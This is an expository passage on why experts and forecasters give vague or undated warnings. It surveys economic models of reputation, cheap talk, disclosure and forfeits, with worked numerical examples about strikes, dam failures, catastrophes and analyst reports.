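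Early predictions are also a little more informative, coming true 73 per cent of the time against 72 for late ones, because quacks make up a larger share of those who speak late. Experts are equally accurate in both months. Smirnov and Starkov note that earlier research found the same pattern in forecasts of company earnings and usually attributed it to analysts copying one another, whereas the analyst in their model has nobody to copy. They also show that allowing further predictions at later dates makes all the predictions more informative, because quacks spread their guesses across more dates.

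A quack who predicts accepts a worse reputation now in exchange for a chance at a better one later. In the two-period example, she will do this only if a reputation of 67 per cent (odds of 2) pays at least twice as well as one of 50 per cent (odds of 1). If pay were proportional to reputation, it would be only a third higher, and predictions could not occur in both months. Smirnov and Starkov argue that many forecasters work in markets with such large rewards at the top, and cite research which found that financial analysts named "All-Stars" earn more than otherwise similar colleagues.

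Without those rewards, any informative predictions must come on the same date, and the advantage of silence can disappear. Suppose that pay is proportional to reputation, that experts have a one-in-five chance of knowing the result by that date, and that the audience learns it immediately afterwards. Quacks then speak only 4 per cent of the time because they fear exposure. A prediction raises an analyst's reputation from 50 to 83 per cent before anyone can check it, and silence lowers it to 45. Whether silence helps or hurts an analyst therefore depends on how steeply her pay rises with her reputation and whether she could have spoken at another time.

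The result about silence is also hard to apply to rare disasters. With the squared payoff and a one-in-five chance of discovery, no equilibrium has predictions in both months if the prior probability of the likelier result is above about 90 per cent. A bank with a 5 per cent chance of failure exceeds that limit, because its chance of survival is 95 per cent.

### Leaving out a condition

The electoral analyst makes either a clear prediction or none. An adviser can also say something true and useful while leaving out the part that would test her. In *Why do experts give simple advice?*, the economist Benjamin Davies considers an expert who can say "take the action" or "take the action if this condition holds". For example, a doctor might recommend a drug to everyone, or only to patients who develop a certain symptom.

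The drug suits half of all patients. Suppose that one doctor in four is competent, and that neither the doctor nor the patient knows whether she is. The symptom she names leads to the right choice 90 per cent of the time if she is competent, and 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance, if she isn't.

The simple advice is right half the time whoever gives it, so the doctor's reputation stays at 25 per cent whatever happens. The conditional advice is right 60 per cent of the time on average. Her reputation rises to 37.5 per cent if it works and falls to about 6 per cent if it fails. As with Holmstrom's managers, these changes average out to zero, so the conditional advice may put off a risk-averse doctor. In one of Davies's examples, the doctor values a right choice by the patient at 1 and her own reputation at w times its square root. She leaves the symptom out of her advice if w is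 more than 3.07.

A simple rule for keeping or dismissing advisers can have the same effect. Suppose the patient will return only if the doctor's reputation is at least as high as it was at the start. The simple advice guarantees that he returns, while the conditional advice carries a 40 per cent risk that he won't. She leaves out the symptom if his return is worth more to her than a quarter of what she gains from a right choice. She would mention it if he promised to return whatever happened, or made clear that he never would.

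The doctor may give less detailed advice when the patient checks carefully for the symptom, because she can't then blame a failure on his misjudging whether he has it. If he sometimes gets this wrong, a failure is weaker evidence about her ability, and she may be more willing to name the symptom.

Davies contrasts his competent experts, who pretend to be ignorant, with the consultants who feign knowledge, and attributes the difference to the two definitions of competence. The two cases also differ in what the audience learns when an expert holds back. A consultant who says "I don't know" sees her reputation fall immediately from 50 to 41 per cent, so she may as well guess. A doctor who leaves out a symptom loses nothing, because the patient doesn't know which symptoms might matter. Davies admits that the patient is an unusually poor judge of what he hasn't been told. An audience that knew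 something about the subject might ask why the advice was so simple.

Davies suggests that his main conclusion still holds when the doctor knows whether she is competent. The version with a rule for rehiring supports this less strongly than he suggests. Every doctor names a condition if the value of being rehired is low enough, but if it is high, the model generally has no equilibrium, so it doesn't predict that doctors give simple advice.

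### More to lose

Doctors who give simple advice still expose their patients to the drug's effects, but an adviser who recommends against anything risky may be able to avoid being tested at all. In *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, by Georgy Lukyanov and Anna Vlasova, an expert sees evidence about a risky project and recommends either it or a safe alternative. Her employer always follows safe advice, and nobody learns anything from the result. He follows risky advice more often when the expert's reputation is high, and if he does, everyone sees whether the project succeeds.

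She recommends the project only if she thinks its probability of success is high enough to justify the risk to her reputation. Let G be what she gains in reputation from a success, L what she loses from a failure, and B any bonus for success. Her minimum probability is then

L / (G + L + B)

Suppose that projects succeed as often as the forecasts in the first section came true, 80 per cent of the time for able experts and 50 per cent for the others, and that there is no bonus. An expert with a reputation of 50 per cent would gain 12 points from a success and lose 21 from a failure, so she needs a project with at least a 65 per cent chance of success to avoid losing reputation on average. With a reputation of 90 per cent, she would gain about 3.5 points or lose nearly 12, and would need a 77 per cent chance. With a reputation of 10 per cent, she would need only 53 per cent. Each threshold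 equals the success rate that people expect from someone of her standing, so more admired experts need better projects to maintain their reputations.

These calculations assume that the two success rates stay fixed. If experts became more selective, their recommended projects would succeed more often, people would expect more of them, and the standard might rise again, as it did for Holmstrom's managers. A bonus worth 10 points of reputation, by contrast, would lower the admired expert's minimum from 77 per cent to below 50.

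The general result is less secure than the example because it assumes that failures do relatively more harm as reputation rises. In an appendix meant to justify this assumption, the higher an expert's initial reputation, the lower her reputation after a failure. Bayes' rule implies the opposite when her standard is held fixed. In the example, a failure leaves the admired expert's reputation at 78 per cent and the average expert's at 29. Lukyanov and Vlasova also suggest that admired experts are cautious partly because employers follow their advice more often and so expose more of their failures. But the chance that the employer follows the advice cancels out of their equation, so an employer who follows advice more often gets the same recommendations and only sees more of their results.

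Safe advice doesn't protect an expert's reputation if its results also reveal how competent she is. *Reputation, Risk, and Visibility* (2025) includes this possibility by allowing competent experts to get better results with the safe option too. It also allows some outcomes to stay in the public record more often than others. An expert who expects people to remember failures and forget successes has a reason to be cautious, even if both would reveal as much about her competence.

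Experts may even stop giving advice permanently when failures reflect more clearly on them. In *Endogenous Vindication*, Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025) study an expert who certifies projects for a series of clients, each of whom then decides how hard to work. If effort becomes easier, clients work harder, so a failure is more clearly the expert's fault. She may then stop certifying projects permanently, which leaves the clients worse off and the public with nothing to learn from. Occasional outside reports on the expert don't prevent the clients' loss, though steady, informative reports eventually restore learning.

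When tests are rare, a weak adviser can instead keep talking for a long time. In an example in *Reputation without a Control Group* (2026), clients carry out advice so intensively that the results reveal something about the adviser's ability only once in 100 occasions. When they do, a weak adviser receives a bad assessment three times in five and a good one otherwise. She loses her protection when the bad assessments outnumber the good by one, which takes five assessments on average, or 500 occasions. The figure is specific to this example, but it shows how an adviser can escape judgement for most of a career without being safe forever.

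### How an undated warning fits

None of these models treats an undated warning directly. Backus and Little's model doesn't include timing. Smirnov and Starkov's analyst chooses when to speak about an event whose date everyone knows, and their results require that the audience can eventually judge her prediction, because otherwise a quack would gain nothing by gambling on one. Davies's expert leaves out a condition, and the cautious expert chooses between two projects.

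A forecaster who leaves out the date may resemble a good consultant with an unanswerable question. She has good evidence that a disaster is coming but knows that nobody can say when, so naming a year would be guessing. Other experts could confirm that the date was unknowable. Or she may resemble Davies's doctor, who could be more exact but holds back because the detail could prove her wrong. Both forecasters would use the same words. It would help an informed audience to tell them apart if the forecaster explained why she gave no date, because others could examine her explanation before the event.

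| What the evaluator can check | Predicted behaviour | Model | Link to an undated warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Empty words, or guesses if the expert cares slightly about the decision | Backus and Little | Analogy: nobody will ever be able to settle the warning |
| The outcome only | False confidence | Backus and Little | Analogy: the pressure is to name a date, even a made-up one |
| Whether the question was answerable | Good experts can admit ignorance | Backus and Little | Analogy: "nobody can say when" is a claim that other experts can assess |
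| The outcome, on a known date | Experts speak once they know; quacks guess, delay or stay silent | Smirnov and Starkov | Analogy only: the model concerns when to speak, not when the event will happen |
| Whether the advice worked, but not what the expert left out | Omitted conditions | *Why do experts give simple advice?* | Analogy: the date is the missing condition |
| The result of risky advice, but nothing about safe advice | Silence about risky options, possibly more so at high standing | *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* | Analogy: leaving out the date is the safe option, if the audience draws no conclusion from it |

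## Calculate what a date gains or costs the forecaster

When a forecaster names a date, the evaluator can raise or lower her reputation on a known day. Whether she gains depends on how often she will be right and how much the evaluator will learn from either result. The following example and its numbers are invented.

Half of all forecasters are informed, and each knows whether she is. Each has a warning to give and can add a deadline or leave it out. If she adds one, the event happens in time with probability pI for an informed forecaster and pU for an uninformed one. The evaluator knows both probabilities, sees the result and uses Bayes' rule to update the forecaster's reputation, which here means the probability that she is informed. If she leaves the deadline out, her reputation stays at 0.5.

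The people who signed the 2010 letter to Ben Bernanke about inflation benefited from something like this last assumption. Bloomberg News' *Fed Critics Say '10 Letter Warning Inflation Still Right* (2014) reported that every signatory who commented still stood by the letter. The historian Niall Ferguson had told readers to "note the absence of a date". Critics thought less of the signatories anyway, and an audience can reasonably mark down an undated warning a little for each year that passes without the predicted event. But there is no agreed day for doing so, and the example ignores this gradual loss.

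### A strike before the end of the year

Suppose that the warning concerns a strike at a port, and that dated warnings come true 60 per cent of the time for informed forecasters and 20 per cent for the others. Assume for now that the evaluator draws no conclusion from the mere fact that someone named a date. If 100 forecasters of each kind do so, 80 will be right, of whom 60 are informed, so a hit raises a forecaster's reputation to 0.75. Of the 120 who are wrong, 40 are informed, so a miss lowers it to 0.333. Before the result is known, each kind can expect

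informed: 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.333 = 0.583
uninformed: 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.333 = 0.417

Informed forecasters gain from naming a date and uninformed ones lose, so at first only the informed have a reason to do it. But the evaluator will notice who has stopped giving undated warnings. Once half of the informed have switched to dates, the undated warnings come from 50 informed forecasters and 100 uninformed ones, and the reputation of anyone who gives an undated warning falls to 0.333. An uninformed forecaster can expect a reputation of 0.417 if she names a date, even if the evaluator gives her no credit for naming it, so she switches too. Eventually everybody names a date, and anyone who didn't would look uninformed.

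Economists call this process unravelling. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained it with the example of a seller whose box can hold up to 100 apples. The seller may say less than he knows, but he may not lie. If he says nothing, buyers conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If he says "at least six", they conclude that there are exactly six. He therefore does best to state the true number.

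A buyer can check the seller's claim by counting the apples, but an uninformed forecaster can name a date as easily as an informed one. Unravelling therefore eliminates undated warnings about the strike without showing which forecasters are informed. The evaluator has to wait for the result, and even then he will be far from sure whether the forecaster was informed.

Unravelling can also be incomplete. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) cites earlier research finding that this happens if disclosure is costly, or if the audience can't tell whether someone who says nothing has anything to disclose. The second condition matters for dates. Good evidence of a strike often doesn't indicate the month, so an evaluator who knows this can't treat a missing date as proof of ignorance.

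*Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) adds that the audience must respond to every small improvement in its beliefs. People who choose among a few options often don't. For example, the patient returns only if his doctor's reputation hasn't fallen. With an audience like him, even an informed forecaster may leave out the strike's date, although naming it would raise her expected reputation.

### A dam that probably won't fail

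Now suppose the forecasters warn that a dam will fail within the year. Such warnings come true 10 per cent of the time for the informed and 5 per cent for the uninformed. An informed warning is twice as likely to come true, but nearly all warnings of either kind are wrong. A hit raises a forecaster's reputation to 0.667 and a miss lowers it only to 0.486, which gives

informed: 0.10 × 0.667 + 0.90 × 0.486 = 0.5045
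uninformed: 0.05 × 0.667 + 0.95 × 0.486 = 0.4955

The informed forecaster still gains from giving a date, but by less than 0.005. Suppose that each public miss also brings ridicule that hurts her as much as losing 0.01 of reputation. She will miss nine times in ten, so she can expect to lose 0.009. The date now leaves her with 0.4955, so she prefers to leave it out. For the dam, a penalty of just over 0.005 per miss is enough to make her leave out the date, whereas for the strike it would have to exceed 0.2.

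Stratton (2026), in *A Theory of Managerial Conservatism Arising From Private Information About Job Performance*, derives a similar penalty for managers whose results only their own employer can see. After a bad year, the employer cuts the manager's pay or she leaves for a worse job. After a good year, she gets only a small rise because no rival knows enough to bid for her. She therefore avoids actions that would reveal her ability, even if she is indifferent to risk. This fits an analyst who writes for her own bank better than it fits a pundit, because rival employers can see a pundit's successes as well as her failures.

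A small penalty makes vagueness possible but doesn't guarantee it. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that disclosure costs prevent unravelling only if they outweigh the benefit of disclosure. In the dam example, that benefit depends on how people interpret an undated warning. If they treat it as neutral, and give no credit for a date in itself, the penalty of 0.01 keeps everyone vague. If they take it as a sign of ignorance, leaving out the date reduces a forecaster's reputation to zero, and even the uninformed will name dates unless the penalty exceeds about 0.52. One profession might therefore always give dates while another with the same odds and penalty never does, because people interpret their undated warnings differently.

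### A catastrophe that leaves no audience

If the odds are still 10 and 5 per cent but the event would kill everybody, including the evaluator, a forecaster whose warning comes true never gains the reputation of 0.667, because nobody is left to judge her. Any survivors after the deadline will know that her prediction missed. Giving a date therefore lowers her reputation from 0.5 to 0.486 in every future in which anyone is alive to judge her, whether or not she is informed.

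The evaluator has made no mistake. The forecaster's reputation under Bayes' rule still averages 0.5 over all possible futures, but that average includes the 7.5 per cent of futures in which the evaluator is dead. The informed forecaster has lost the only result that could have set her apart. Both kinds of forecaster have the same reason to leave out the date, so the audience can't tell from an undated warning of such a catastrophe which kind gave it. An undated warning of the strike, by contrast, would have counted against the forecaster.

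A single miss does little harm to a forecaster's reputation. If the odds were the same every year, it would take thirteen misses in a row to bring her reputation as low as one wrong warning of a strike does. Concern for reputation explains why she gives no date here only if she has no stronger reason to give one, such as wanting people to prepare in time.

### A forfeit for being wrong

Grossman also considered qualities that a seller can't prove. A buyer can't easily check how well a car is built, but he can see whether it breaks down, so a warranty against breakdown can take the place of a claim about quality. A forecaster could promise to give something up if the event doesn't happen by her deadline.

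Let a reputation of 1 be worth 1 to her, and let c be the value of what she forfeits after a miss. Suppose that the audience takes everyone who names a date to be informed and everyone who doesn't to be uninformed. If these beliefs are correct, the audience is already certain about each forecaster, and a miss costs her the forfeit but none of her reputation. A forecaster whose warning comes true with probability p can then expect 1 − c(1 − p) if she names a date and zero if she doesn't. The informed name a date, and the uninformed do not, if

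1 − c(1 − pI) ≥ 0 and 1 − c(1 − pU) ≤ 0

which together give

1/(1 − pU) ≤ c ≤ 1/(1 − pI)

For the strike, any forfeit between 1.25 and 2.5 completely separates the two kinds. For the dam, the forfeit must lie between 1.053 and 1.111, so whoever sets it would have to know the value of a reputation to within a few per cent.

| | Strike | Dam | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated warning comes true (informed, uninformed) | 60%, 20% | 10%, 5% | 10%, 5% |
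| Reputation after a hit | 0.75 | 0.667 | Nobody left to judge |
| Reputation after a miss | 0.333 | 0.486 | 0.486 |
| Expected reputation with a date (informed, uninformed) | 0.583, 0.417 | 0.5045, 0.4955 | 0.486 for both, if anyone survives |
| Forfeit that separates them | 1.25 to 2.5 | 1.053 to 1.111 | None, if reputation has value only after the deadline |

Informed forecasters have little reason to want this arrangement. With a forfeit of 1.08 for the dam, an informed forecaster gains a reputation worth 1 but expects to lose 0.972, which leaves her 0.028. Even for the strike, the lowest forfeit that works leaves her 0.5, no more than she had when everyone was vague. The audience benefits because it learns whom to believe. If undated warnings still left a forecaster with 0.5, a forfeit inside the range would discourage informed forecasters from giving dates too, just as the small penalty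 did for the dam.

In Grossman's model, sellers of every quality offer a complete warranty, so the warranty doesn't reveal which kind of seller a buyer has found. The buyer doesn't care, because the warranty covers his whole loss. People in a town below a dam can't be compensated like that, so they need to know whether the warning is good.

### Paying the warner first

If a reputation has value only after the deadline, an ordinary forfeit cannot separate the two kinds of forecaster for a catastrophe forecast. The reputation and the forfeit both matter only if the world survives, and in that case either kind of forecaster gets 1 − c for naming a date, which is the value of the reputation minus the forfeit. Both kinds name a date if c is less than 1, and neither does if c is more than 1.

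The remedy is to give the forecaster something before the deadline. Suppose somebody who doubts the warning gives her money now, and she agrees to repay 100 if the world survives to the deadline. An informed forecaster puts the chance of survival at 90 per cent, so she expects to repay 90. An uninformed one puts it at 95 per cent, so she expects to repay 95. Only the informed forecaster would therefore accept an advance between 90 and 95. The repayment is between 1.053 and 1.111 times the advance, the same range as for the dam, because the advance replaces a reputation worth 1.

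This calculation counts only money. If accepting the offer also gave a forecaster a reputation worth 3 to her before the deadline, the range would fall to between 87 and 92. If instead she and the lender could both earn 5 per cent elsewhere by the deadline, the advance would have to be between about 86 and 90, so a modest change in interest rates matters as much as the difference between an informed and an uninformed forecaster. Caplan, who describes a real bet of this form in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, calls it "primarily a bet that annualized real interest rates stay below 5.5%".

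The forecaster must also be free to spend the advance. If the lender makes her keep it in a locked account as security, she gets nothing from it in either future. But if she spends it, she may not be able to pay him the 100.

The lender has a difficulty of his own. If he pays 92 and only informed forecasters accept, the chance of repayment is 90 per cent and he expects to get back 90. He must regard the missing 2 as the price of finding out who is informed, or else believe that even the informed exaggerate the danger. (He might also reason that money will be no use to him if the world ends, but he could have spent the 92 before then.)

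Another remedy is to judge the warning by an early sign. Xia (2025), in *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States*, considers a firm that hires a consultant to predict a product's profits over many years but must pay her long before they are known. The firm can base her pay on early sales. Xia shows that even very noisy evidence can be enough to make an expert gather information and report it honestly if the evidence helps distinguish all the possible outcomes, though the cost may be very high.

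Suppose a sign appears beforehand in 70 per cent of cases when a catastrophe is coming and 30 per cent of cases when one isn't. A forecaster who promises that the sign will appear is right 34 per cent of the time if she is informed and 32 per cent if she isn't. If she can benefit from her reputation before the catastrophe, a forfeit between about 1.47 and 1.52 separates informed forecasters from uninformed ones. The upper limit is only 3 per cent above the lower one, compared with nearly 6 per cent for the advance. Everyone must also agree on the sign beforehand.

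### How much depends on the assumptions

Forecasters in these calculations are indifferent to risk. A moderate dislike of it changes less than one might expect. If the value of a reputation is its square root, as it was for the doctor who left out the symptom, an informed forecaster still prefers to name a date for both the strike and the dam. To make her indifferent, a fall in reputation from 0.5 to 0.333 must hurt her as much as a rise from 0.5 to 1 would please her. This is true if she values a reputation r at −1/r. The expected value of 1/r after an informed warning is then

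pI × (pI + pU)/pI + (1 − pI) × (2 − pI − pU)/(1 − pI) = 2

which is exactly what she has without a date, whatever the odds. If she is any more cautious than this, she leaves out the date even for the strike.

If she doesn't know whether she is informed, much less caution is enough to make her vague. When she thinks she is equally likely to be informed or uninformed, she expects a date to leave her reputation at 0.5, as Holmstrom's managers would, so any dislike of risk, however slight, makes her vague. If she thinks she is 70 per cent likely to be informed, she expects a reputation of 0.533 from dating the strike warning and 0.502 from dating the dam warning. A penalty of 0.002 for each miss is then enough to stop her from dating the dam warning.

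Overconfidence is harder to deal with. An uninformed forecaster who is convinced she is informed will accept an advance of 92, because she expects to repay only 90. Her acceptance shows she believes in the danger, but not that she has good evidence for it. Forfeits and advances separate people by the odds they believe they have, which are only assumed to match their real odds.

The example also fixes the question and lets the evaluator know how often each kind is right. In *Falsifiability*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) show that when an expert chooses her own claim, a fine for being wrong can fail to deter someone who knows nothing. Suppose an urn contains balls of up to ten colours in unknown proportions. An expert is offered 1 to name a colour as impossible, but must pay a fine of 8 if the next ball is that colour. Someone who has looked inside can always name a colour with at most a 10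 per cent chance of being drawn, so her expected fine is no more than 0.8 and she accepts. Someone who has never seen the urn can pick one of the ten colours at random. Her chance of paying the fine is exactly 10 per cent whatever the urn contains, so she accepts too.

They prove that the problem remains, even with unlimited data and an arbitrarily large fine, if the expert only has to offer a theory that the data could refute. A contract can separate informed experts from uninformed ones if it has a better-designed test and a penalty for failing it, but not if it only pays for success. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023) argue that requiring a refutable theory can still expose worthless theories if informed experts are able to learn more. Someone other than the forecaster should therefore choose the event and deadline for a dated warning, because an uninformed forecaster could otherwise pick a strike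 that is almost certain to happen.

Audiences also forget some forecasts. If they are equally likely to forget hits and misses, naming a date affects a forecaster's reputation less, but the informed still gain and the uninformed still lose. The result can change if the forecaster reminds everyone of her hits while many of her misses are forgotten. If people remember fewer than three in eight of the wrong warnings about a strike, and don't allow for the ones they have forgotten, even an uninformed forecaster gains by naming a date. For the dam, the threshold is about 65 per cent. This kind of forgetting encourages forecasters to name dates but makes those dates weaker evidence. If people instead remember the misses and forget most of the hits, even informed forecasters prefer to be vague about the strike. The catastrophe is the extreme case of this, because nobody can remember a hit.

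People can still have an incentive to build a reputation when others have short memories. *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (2022) studies a patient player who meets a series of others, each of whom knows only how often he took each action in the last few rounds. Its main reputation result holds however short that record is. But that player can show good conduct in every round, while a forecaster who warns of a dam failure may wait years for one informative result. Forfeits also depend on memory, because they help only if somebody remembers to collect them. If people collect only half of the forfeits due for wrong warnings of a strike, each must double to between 2.5 and 5 to have the same effect.

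## Rule out other reasons for vagueness

A forecaster who warns that a dam will fail but leaves out the date may be protecting her reputation. It's also possible that she doesn't know the date, wants the town to act, or fears that naming a date would start a panic. These other reasons would still apply if nobody ever judged her ability. An observer can distinguish them from a concern for reputation only by looking at how she behaves when the circumstances change.

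### Wanting a particular decision

Suppose an engineer advises a town council on flood defences. She knows how much the council ought to spend by its own standards, but she lives by the river and wants it to spend £0.1 million more than that. The council knows only that the right amount by its standards is between £0 and £1 million, with every amount equally likely. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between what the council spends and what that side wants. Crawford and Sobel (1982) solved games of this kind in *Strategic Information Transmission*, the paper that founded the study of cheap talk.

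If the council believed exact figures, she would add 0.1 to hers. Expecting this, the council would subtract 0.1, so she would add 0.2, and so on. It can still believe a coarser message. Suppose she says only "low" or "high", with a border at c. The council then spends the middle of whichever range she names. An engineer exactly at the border must be indifferent between the two words, so the spending she wants, c + 0.1, must lie halfway between the two amounts:

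c + 0.1 = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2]

This gives c = 0.3. The council spends £150,000 after "low" and £650,000 after "high". A third message is impossible because each range must be 0.4 longer than the one below it. Even if the lowest range had no length, the other two would need lengths of 0.4 and 0.8, which add up to 1.2, more than the whole scale.

The advice removes 63 per cent of the council's average loss, but its vagueness hurts the engineer too. Her average loss is about 0.041, and would be 0.01 if she could prove the exact figure.

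Ottaviani and Sørensen's forecasters could also send at most two messages in their main model, so the motive can't be inferred from the number of messages. The position of the border between the messages is more helpful. The engineer's alarm covers 70 per cent of the possible cases and her reassurance covers 30 per cent. If she wanted the council to spend £0.1 million less, the border would move to 0.7 and her reassurance would be the vaguer message. An adviser who wants a particular decision is therefore vaguer when she argues for that decision.

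She also becomes more precise as her aims approach the council's. If their aims differ by 0.05, she can send three different messages, and if they differ by 0.01, she can send seven. At 0.25 or more, she can't convey anything. This model doesn't require the council ever to find out whether she was right, whereas reputational cheap talk does.

Stein (1989), in *Cheap Talk and the Fed*, applied this reasoning to a central bank that knows its own policy goals better than investors do. Investors act today on the policy they expect later, so the bank may gain by making them expect a slightly different policy from the one it intends. They would distrust an exact announcement for this reason, but they can believe a range. A perfect forecasting record would not remove their distrust, because they doubt the bank's honesty rather than its skill.

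### Knowledge that is itself vague

The engineer and the bank both know something more precise than what they say. A witness who tells the police that a burglar was tall may not know anything more precise. She is sure that he wasn't 160 cm and wouldn't be surprised by 185, but she can't say whether 176 would count. If the police insist on a figure, she will have to invent part of it.

Xiao and Zang (2025), in *Vague Knowledge*, argue that much of what people know about the future is vague. They define vague information as a set of outcomes without a sharp boundary, where some outcomes clearly belong, others clearly don't, and some are borderline. Words can convey such information faithfully, but a number adds precision that the speaker doesn't have.

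Xiao and Zang tested the idea on 241,045 reports that share analysts wrote about S&P 500 companies between 1995 and 2012. The average report had 48 sentences. About 57 per cent of sentences contained no dollar or percentage sign, and 38 per cent contained a hedging word such as "may" or "roughly". They used FinBERT, a language model trained on financial text, to classify each sentence as positive, negative or neutral, then compared the tone of each report with the error in the analyst's earnings forecast.

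When analysts wrote cheerfully, their earnings forecasts tended to be too low, and when they wrote gloomily, too high. The tone of their prose would not have predicted these errors if they had put everything they knew into their numbers. A January 2012 report on Google praised the company for reinvesting in innovation with "better focus" and forecast earnings of $36.06 a share. On Xiao and Zang's account, the forecast probably left out the praise, because the analyst couldn't convert better focus into an earnings figure.

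The effect is small. A rise of one standard deviation in tone was associated with a fall in forecast error of 6 per cent of its standard deviation, or about six cents of earnings on a $50 share. When Xiao and Zang compared only reports by the same analyst on the same company, the coefficient on tone shrank from −0.0038 to −0.0011, which reduces the six cents to less than two.

Tone predicted errors twice as strongly in reports with unusually few numbers as in other reports. The coefficients imply that it predicted errors nearly four times as strongly in reports with many hedging words as in less hedged reports. (Xiao and Zang say "almost triple", which is the size of the increase.) This second comparison is less certain because the effect in the less hedged reports is too small to distinguish from zero.

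Tone also predicted how analysts would later revise their forecasts. The link was strongest nine months to a year before the company announced its results and disappeared in the last three months, although only 2,367 reports came from that final period. We would expect this pattern if analysts waited for better evidence before changing their numbers.

The same findings would fit analysts who protect their reputations. An analyst could keep her number close to what everyone expects and put the rest of what she knows into prose that nobody will score. Her tone would then predict her errors too. Xiao and Zang set this possibility aside by assuming that analysts have no conflict of interest with their institutional clients. One of their reasons is that those clients vote on analysts, and the votes affect analysts' pay and careers. But this is a career concern, and career concerns prevent honest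 reporting in Ottaviani and Sørensen's models.

Xiao and Zang tested two other explanations. The first was that analysts are merely reluctant to put a number on bad news. If so, only negative sentences should predict errors, but positive ones predicted them about equally well. Reluctance may still play some part, since negative sentences predicted later revisions twice as strongly as positive ones. The second was that analysts delay their numbers to give favoured clients an early advantage. Results were similar for analysts with less reason to do this, including those not ranked as stars. That doesn't rule out concern for reputation, because an analyst who isn't yet a star may be especially anxious to become one.

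### Preventing others from exploiting the answer

*The Gatekeeping Expert’s Dilemma* (Matsuno 2025) uses an example to show why an expert with a veto may choose to be vague. A company's manager wants to record the highest possible value for an asset that rarely trades. The auditor knows what value she considers right, but the manager knows only that it lies between 1 and 9 million, with every amount equally likely. Her loss is the square of the gap between their figures, in millions, if she accepts his, and 1 if she rejects it, so she will accept any figure within 1 million of her own.

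If she tells the manager that the right value is 5 million, he will report 6 million, the most she will accept. Exact advice therefore always leaves her with a loss of 1. If she says nothing, he reports 8 million, which she rejects three-quarters of the time. Her average loss is then 0.83.

Her best strategy is to divide the scale into five equal ranges and tell the manager which one contains her value. If she says "between 4.2 and 5.8", the most she will accept could be anything from 5.2 to 6.8. He reports 5.2, because she is certain to accept it and a higher figure isn't worth the risk of rejection. He knows enough to make an acceptable report but too little to exploit her tolerance fully, so her average loss falls to 0.25.

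Matsuno points out that Crawford and Sobel's adviser, by contrast, would like to convey more, but nobody would believe her. The engineer would therefore welcome a way to prove her exact figure, whereas the auditor would rather not reveal hers.

Matsuno suggests that vague guidance may partly explain why auditors approve more than 99 per cent of American public companies' accounts, but the rate would be just as high if companies simply followed the rules. Vague guidance does not show that an auditor is too close to her client either. A more independent auditor, who finds it easier to reject a report, must usually give more exact guidance. But when managers are strongly tempted to exaggerate, greater independence can lead her to convey less information overall.

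Another of Matsuno's applications is the bank stress test, in which a regulator judges whether a bank could survive a crisis. If the regulator revealed exactly how it reached its verdict, banks could prepare for the test and neglect their safety. This explanation for vagueness applies only if the listener can profit from the exact answer at the speaker's expense. A farmer can't exploit a rain forecast like this, so a vague rain forecast must have another explanation. When the explanation does apply, the speaker can give the exact answer once the listener has made his choice.

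### Keeping room to act

Some people may be vague because they will have to make a decision later and want more options. In *Policy Vagueness and Reputational Concern*, Cheng, Deng and Sun (2025) study a leader who sends guidance to two local officials with opposite preferences. Each official tries out a policy, everyone sees which policy suits the citizens, and the leader then adopts one of those tried or neither. She doesn't know at first which policy she will prefer. Vague guidance gives her more choice because it leads the officials to try different policies, whereas clear guidance leads both to try the same one.

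She also cares about her reputation, meaning here the citizens' confidence that her aims match theirs. Suppose they are at first 70 per cent confident of this, and her early hunch about which policy she will prefer is right 90 per cent of the time. Her payoff is β times their final confidence, plus 1 if she adopts the policy she prefers. By Cheng and colleagues' formula, she gives clear guidance if β is between about 1.16 and 3.86, and vague guidance if it is lower or higher.

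When β is low, she will adopt the policy she prefers whatever people think, so she wants both policies tried. When β is high, she won't adopt an unpopular policy in any case, so clear guidance would only narrow her choice. In between, she may want an unpopular policy but hesitate because it would damage her reputation. If both officials have followed clear guidance and the policy proves unpopular, citizens suspect that she wanted it, and the probability they give to her sharing their aims falls from 70 to about 21 per cent before she decides anything. She is then willing to adopt the policy more often because she has less reputation left to lose.

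Cheng and colleagues suggest that managers early and late in their careers will give subordinates more discretion than mid-career managers do. In Lukyanov and Vlasova's model, by contrast, experts may become steadily more cautious as their standing rises. If senior people are vaguer than their juniors, that alone doesn't show which motive explains the difference.

A leader who wants room to act has most reason to be vague about her plans. A health minister could say there is a 30 per cent chance of a flu epidemic by February and still leave open whether she would close the schools. If she also withholds the 30 per cent figure, she must have some further reason. For example, there may be a published rule that schools close when the risk reaches 25 per cent, so giving her figure would commit her to closing them.

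### Agreement, misreading and panic

A group can also issue a vague warning when each member has a precise estimate. Suppose six geologists privately put the chance that a hillside will collapse within twenty years at 5, 10, 20, 30, 50 and 70 per cent. All six will sign a letter saying there is "a real risk of collapse". Only three will sign if it says "at least a 30 per cent chance", and only two if it says "at least 50". Whoever drafts the letter may therefore keep it vague to get more signatures.

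The 2010 letter to Ben Bernanke had many signatories, so it may have left out a date because they couldn't agree on one. Niall Ferguson found the omission useful afterwards, but that doesn't show why the drafters made it. Earlier drafts, or what the signatories wrote separately at the time, would be better evidence. If they gave dates under their own names, concern for their reputations would be a poor explanation for the letter's missing date.

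A forecaster may avoid giving a number for fear of false precision. She may have a rough figure in mind but expect newspapers to repeat it as if she had measured it. In 2011 an analyst wrote that the profile of a new Pfizer drug "sets it up to be a blockbuster". Xiao and Zang remark that "a 73% chance" would have implied more precision than the circumstances justified. A forecaster with this worry could still give a range, such as "about 70 per cent, though 50 or 85 wouldn't surprise me". If she gives one to a statistician but not to a journalist, she probably fears being misread. If she won't give one even to the statistician, that fear is a weaker explanation.

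A date can also change what people do. If a regulator announced that a bank would fail in June, depositors would withdraw their money in May and the bank might fail sooner. If a flood warning has a deadline, people may go home the day after it passes while the river is still rising. A dated warning may also lead people to prevent the disaster, which makes the forecaster look wrong. A forecaster who worries about looking wrong in this way is still concerned about reputation, even though the worry starts from the warning's effect on behaviour.

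### Two ways to separate the motives

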